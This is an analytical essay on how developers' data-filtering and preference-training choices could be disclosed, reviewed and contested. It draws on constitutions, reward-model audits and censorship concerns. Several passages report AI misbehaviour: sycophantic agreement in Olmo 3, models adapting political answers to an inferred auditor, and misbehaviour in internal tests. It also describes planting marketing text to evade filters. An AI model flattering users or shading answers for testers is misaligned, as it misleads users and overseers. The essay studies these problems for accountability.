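In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) argues that laws like those in California and the EU require the wrong information. Orr writes that knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why it is there or how anyone could contest it. People build datasets through a long series of improvised choices, then document the process as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers never learn that a step could have gone differently. Orr therefore doubts that more detailed lists of contents would make developers more accountable.

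Tu's change log supports the point about tidy accounts because it records failed filter rules that a description of the final data would have left out. Orr is also right that OpenAI's California summary gives no usable reasons, since "performance and accuracy" would justify almost any filter.

Developers seem more willing to give a general reason for processing data than specific facts about its contents. Among the open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman studied, 14 of 27 stated the purpose of processing, but only one identified its largest public datasets and none gave a full breakdown by domain. AIAL found in August that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although they are asked to in the EU template. Auditors need both the reasons and the facts, because they can check a reason such as "to remove spam" only against the text that the filter removed.

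Developers explain their limited disclosure mainly by competition, as in xAI's lawsuit, and by copyright. Orr acknowledges that copyright holders' lawsuits have given companies an incentive to keep their datasets opaque. Bloomberg Law (2025) reported in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers they shouldn't require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

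These concerns are serious, but they apply to some parts of a good record much more than others. A list of sources could help both a competitor and a plaintiff. The weights of a quality classifier or a well-tested rewriting prompt may have cost a lot to develop, and a rival could use them immediately. A sentence stating the judgment behind a filter reveals far less, as does a keep rate for a broad kind of text. A rival can't rebuild a filter from its keep rates for formal and informal English, but keep rates for individual websites would reveal much more about the sources.

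Copyright is also a weaker reason for withholding details about preference pairs than about web text. Disclosing which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers doesn't reveal whose books or articles are in the pretraining data. It could reveal that a developer trained on outputs from a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use, which might be why some companies don't disclose it. That reason is less plausible for a developer that used only its own models.

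## Reviewing and contesting a transformation

Disclosing a transformation lets people object to it, but an objection achieves little unless someone has to answer it. Constitutions and reward models have had more outside scrutiny than data transformations, so past objections to those two give some idea of what objections can change.

### Changes to constitutions

Anthropic's first published constitution, from 2023, was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as Fortune (2026) recounts. That same year, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company used the public version to train a small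 experimental model. It later added one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains its reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) mentions feedback from outside experts, and Anthropic names 17 outside commenters, including a bishop, in the acknowledgements to the document itself. The acknowledgements don't explain what any commenter objected to or what changed as a result.

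The company has since met scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes these meetings "might inform" the constitution and the company's training and tests. One conversation, about how mentors help people keep to their values, led to an experiment. Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a brief reminder of its ethical commitments mid-task, and Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests. The company doesn't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. This practical result came from a suggestion rather than an objection. A participant in one meeting told Scientific American that people there had wondered "what do we do with this information now that we have it".

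Changes to OpenAI's Model Spec are easier to trace. OpenAI used feedback on the first version, from 2024, and later ran a larger consultation, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

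OpenAI adopted some of the changes it drew from these disagreements, postponed some and rejected others. Its *Model Release Notes* record improvements based on this input in September 2025. They also date and summarize later revisions, up to August 2026, on subjects such as mental health, teenage users and questions with false premises.

OpenAI acknowledges that the consultation had weaknesses. It chose the prompts itself, and it didn't ask participants whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant. The reasoning model had also learned from human preference data before it ranked anything, so some of the 80 percent agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

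In both companies, staff decide what changes. A constitution also reaches the model partly through transformations, such as the synthetic data and rankings that Claude produces from Anthropic's constitution. A critic can quote a sentence from the constitution and dispute it, but can't see how Claude applied that sentence when ranking a particular pair of answers. Since Anthropic wants its training to be consistent with the constitution, a critic who could see the rankings would have good grounds to object to any that rewarded dishonesty.

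### Audits of reward models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models favoured words about individual goals, such as "success", more than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", less. One developer had used the same preference data to train a model of each kind. The Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest.

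The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical preference pairs. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 pairs. They estimate that countering it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and that many did not close the gap between Qwen-based models and the other two kinds. An auditor who read only the preference pairs would have missed that the difference came from pretraining.

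The labels for such a remedy needn't cost much. Labels for 100,000 prompts would cost about $3,700 at the price Geng and colleagues give for having GPT-4o score answers. But the developer would be replacing some of the base model's values with GPT-4o's. One-word answers are also a narrow test of values, and closing the gap shows only that two reward models agree, not that either has the priorities people want.

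Other audits compare reward models with people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on questions from US opinion surveys. It converted each model's scores for the answers into percentages and compared these with how different groups of people had answered. The percentages depend on how widely a model spreads its scores. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 percent, but halving the scores would cut the top answer's share to 51 percent without changing the order of the answers. The ranking of groups by how closely a model matched them is more informative, and it was fairly similar across the seven models (an average rank correlation of 0.67). The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education.

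*EVALUESTEER* (2025) used questions from the World Values Survey and found that reward models preferred secular answers that emphasise self-expression. Those preferences don't sound much like those of the group Elle identified. Both results may be right, because the two audits used different models and questions, and Elle collected most of the data in 2024. Anyone who objects to the politics of reward models in general will therefore have to specify a model and a test.

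As a simple remedy, Elle also told the models in the prompt which group's views to represent. With this instruction, most models matched the group's opinions less well, and two became more likely to reward stereotypes.

Finding a bias doesn't show who introduced it. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which studies bias against African American Language, notes that outsiders can learn little about who labelled most reward datasets. The developers of the reward models also had no duty to respond to the audits.

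### Constitutions, reward models and transformations compared

The table compares the three from the position of someone with an objection.

| Question | Constitution | Reward model | Data transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people examine? | A published text | The scores, if the developer releases the model | The rule and the rejected text, if the developer kept and released them |
| Who can examine it? | Anyone | Anyone if the model is open, otherwise the developer | Anyone for fully open models such as Olmo 3, otherwise the developer |
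| Can affected people tell? | Often, by comparing an answer with the text | Only with tests that most people can't run | Rarely |
| Where can they object? | To OpenAI through feedback forms. Anthropic has mostly consulted people it invited. | Usually only by publishing an audit | Usually only by publishing an audit, and for closed models there is little to audit |
| What does a remedy cost? | Little for the text, but the model then needs more training | New preference pairs and retraining, or a different base model | From about a day on one chip for preference training to a whole new pretraining run |

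Transformations do worst on the third question. If a quality filter drops a school newspaper's articles, the editors never hear about it. A user whose chatbot abandons a correct answer can't tell that a pair-building rule contributed. So a lack of complaints about a transformation is very weak evidence that it does no harm.

The quickest remedy for any of the three is to go back to an earlier model. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI had meant to improve the length of responses, but its monitoring tools then flagged more content. Going back works only while the earlier version is still available, and it undoes every other change made since.

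### A review procedure

A developer can't fully review every transformation, so it needs a way to choose. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains that in company reporting, accountants call information material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence a reader's decisions. By the same test, a transformation deserves full review if knowing its effects could change what a user, a regulator or an affected group decides to do. Warning signs include large differences between groups in the share of data kept, a rule about a contested subject such as religion or sex, and preferred answers that come from a model with known flaws. Pretraining filters should be reviewed early because they are the most expensive to undo.

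The reviewers should come from outside the team that built the step, and some from outside the company. Someone other than the team's manager should choose them. Small panels can easily miss minority objections. If 20 percent of people would object to a rule, a random panel of three has a 51 percent chance of including none of them, compared with 11 percent for a panel of ten. If a filter mostly removes one dialect, appointing people who speak that dialect is better still.

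Reviewers should see real decisions before they see the rule. OpenAI's participants ranked actual answers instead of reading the Model Spec, a method that lets people without technical training take part. For a filter, reviewers can judge the same mix of kept and dropped texts as in a keep-rate audit. However, people using this method judge each case by itself, and OpenAI found that its participants didn't weigh one principle against another. Reviewers therefore also need to see the tradeoffs between alternatives. For instance, a looser threshold might keep 10,000 more pages of health advice but also 3,000 more pages of pornography.

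If the developer then changes the rule, it should run the new version on the same texts and show the reviewers the results. OpenAI's consultation lacked this check.

The record of the review should give the votes and reasons for each kind of text, because an average can hide a serious dispute, as OpenAI's 80 percent figure did for political and sexual content. Counting votes also treats all reviewers as equally affected. Suppose nine reviewers approve a filter, but the tenth objects and is the only one who speaks the dialect it removes most often. The developer might still keep the filter but should answer the objection in writing and name the person who made the decision.

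Finally, the developer should decide in advance what would make it reconsider an approved transformation. Good reasons include a new version of the classifier or rewriting model, a large shift in keep rates, an unexpected test result, and an outside objection with evidence. Approval should also lapse after a fixed period, since the data and the model's uses change even when the rule doesn't. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) applies expiry to fairness audits of models that run on their providers' servers. The developer can reopen a decision only if it has kept the rejected text.

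The Olmo team's filter for "Chinese political values" would be a good first case to review. Reviewers might see one answer that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, a second that presents Beijing's position on Taiwan as fact, and a third that accurately describes that position and attributes it to Beijing. Many reviewers would remove the first and keep the third, but someone could apply the label to all three because the team didn't define it. Reviewers might also ask whether the filter treats other governments' positions the same way.

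*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) identified a distinctive political framing in Qwen 2.5 by looking for features that four Western-trained models did not share. According to the paper, comparing Qwen with more similar models might not have singled out the same framing.

### Testing the finished model instead

A developer could reply that none of this is necessary, because only the finished model affects anyone. Tests of the finished model can detect a problem whatever caused it, and outsiders can run them without the developer's help. OpenAI publishes a set of tests designed to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible.

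Such tests are less likely to cover a judgment that nobody wrote down. For example, the Olmo team's own tests missed the rise in sycophantic agreement. Reading the preference pairs did not reveal it either, so this case supports better tests at least as much as it supports reviewing data. But a reviewer who tested the models that wrote the answers would have had a reason to test Olmo 3 for sycophantic agreement.

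Test results can also depend on who the model infers is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six leading models on survey questions that divide Americans by party. On the 30 most partisan questions, cues that the questioner leaned right moved the models' answers almost seven times as far as cues that the questioner leaned left. A standard test of political bias may therefore partly measure how a model adapts its answers to the kind of person it infers is running the test.

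Even a reliable test doesn't show which step to change. If a model's developer discloses nothing, testing is the best outsiders can do, but those who object based on test results can only ask for different behaviour.

### The number of steps

Modern training involves too many data decisions to review them all in full. If a developer has 200 steps and a full review of each takes 40 hours, reviewing them all would take 8,000 hours. The developer could instead spend half an hour on each step judging whether it is material, then fully review the ten most important. That would take 100 hours for the screening and 400 for the full reviews, or 500 in total.

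This approach could miss mild filters whose combined effect is large, so the developer should also measure keep rates for the whole sequence. If those rates look wrong, the reviewers can work backwards to find the filters responsible.

The half-hour screening will also make mistakes, so the developer should fully review a few of the remaining 190 steps, chosen at random. Reviewing 20 would add 800 hours. If the screening had wrongly passed 19 important steps, the random reviews would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it had wrongly passed only two, the chance would be 20 percent. Random reviews are therefore useful for checking whether the screening misses many important steps, but they are unlikely to catch a single bad one.

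### Evasion and poisoning

Publishing a filter can help people write text that evades it. A company that wants models to recommend its products could imitate whatever style a quality classifier prefers. Graf and colleagues also found that planted marketing claims often survive rewriting. This objection to publishing is strongest for filters that target spam and deliberate manipulation.

If a developer publishes a filter's rule after collecting the text for a training run, the rule can't help anyone evade the filter in that run. It could help people evade the filter in later collections, so a developer that plans to reuse the filter has a reason to hold back some details.

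Keeping a quality filter secret also protects less against manipulation than it might seem to. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from a published description. Rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the pages' scores on three classifiers, so a manipulator may not need to know which one a developer uses.

The developer can publish the judgment behind a filter and the share of each broad kind of text it keeps, and show the exact thresholds, classifier weights and lists of blocked sites only to reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. Outsiders then have to trust the reviewers on those details, which is another reason the team's manager shouldn't choose the reviewers. The same arrangement suits filters for dangerous material, because a detailed list of what to remove could help an attacker.

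### A manual for censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment researchers are unintentionally building "a Censor's Toolkit". The methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing history or criticising a government. Filtering pretraining data changes a model most deeply but requires the most resources. Preference training requires fewer resources, and whoever chooses the data and the labellers can steer the model towards their own views. Hidden instructions and output filters are the easiest to change and have the shallowest effect.

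They give examples of each. According to reports they cite, China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also discuss Elon Musk's changes to Grok, apparently made through its system prompt. Censorship can also spread without any instruction. Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the text available for training.

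Ball and Hackemann want developers to release their alignment policies, methods and datasets, at least to independent auditors. They also call for better tests of censorship that don't depend on a developer's cooperation, and for users to have competing models to choose from. They want alignment research to continue, because badly aligned models can also do serious harm. One of their two criteria for misuse is that a decision serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it. A review open to outsiders would help make such decisions easier to see and to challenge.

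There is still some case for secrecy, because a well-tested prompt for rewriting text towards one viewpoint could save a censor some work. Ball and Hackemann point out that written guidelines are easier to repurpose than a process that requires new preference data. But a government that controls an AI developer can build such tools anyway, and secrecy would help it hide what it had removed. A censor gains little from knowing the judgment behind someone else's filter or how that filter affects different groups. As with evasion, the developer can show the parts that are easiest to misuse only to reviewers.

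Review works badly when the censor runs it, because a government could appoint loyal reviewers, record no dissent and present the result as independent approval. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that transparency rules don't solve the problem when the state is the malicious actor or the developer is beyond the law's reach. In those cases, outsiders have to fall back on testing the model.

### Which transformations people could contest

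People could contest some transformations much as they could contest a constitution, because the rules are short enough to read and dispute. These include blocklists, filters on named topics, rewriting prompts, limits on particular sources, and lists of attributes that should or shouldn't count. For example, a critic of C4's blocklist can point to a word and show which medical pages the filter removed because of it. For most models, developers would only need to publish the rules and make someone responsible for replying to objections.

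Reading is not enough to review quality classifiers, similarity thresholds and most pair-building rules. "Prefer the larger model's answer" is a clear rule, but a reader couldn't tell from it that a model trained on it will give in to users more often. Augmentations made by adding noise to embeddings can't be read at all. People can contest these steps only as they contest reward models, by testing what comes out and publishing the results.

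So far, neither route works when a developer doesn't disclose a step and outsiders can't separate its effects from those of the rest of training. This is the case for most filters applied to closed models' training data. It is also the case for paraphrases written by a model that the developer doesn't name, since a hidden preference can pass through text that looks faithful. Even a willing developer may be unable to answer an objection to an old pretraining filter if nobody saved the text it rejected. Developers could avoid this in future by saving a random sample of rejected pages, since 100,000 pages at 5 kilobytes each take up only half a gigabyte.
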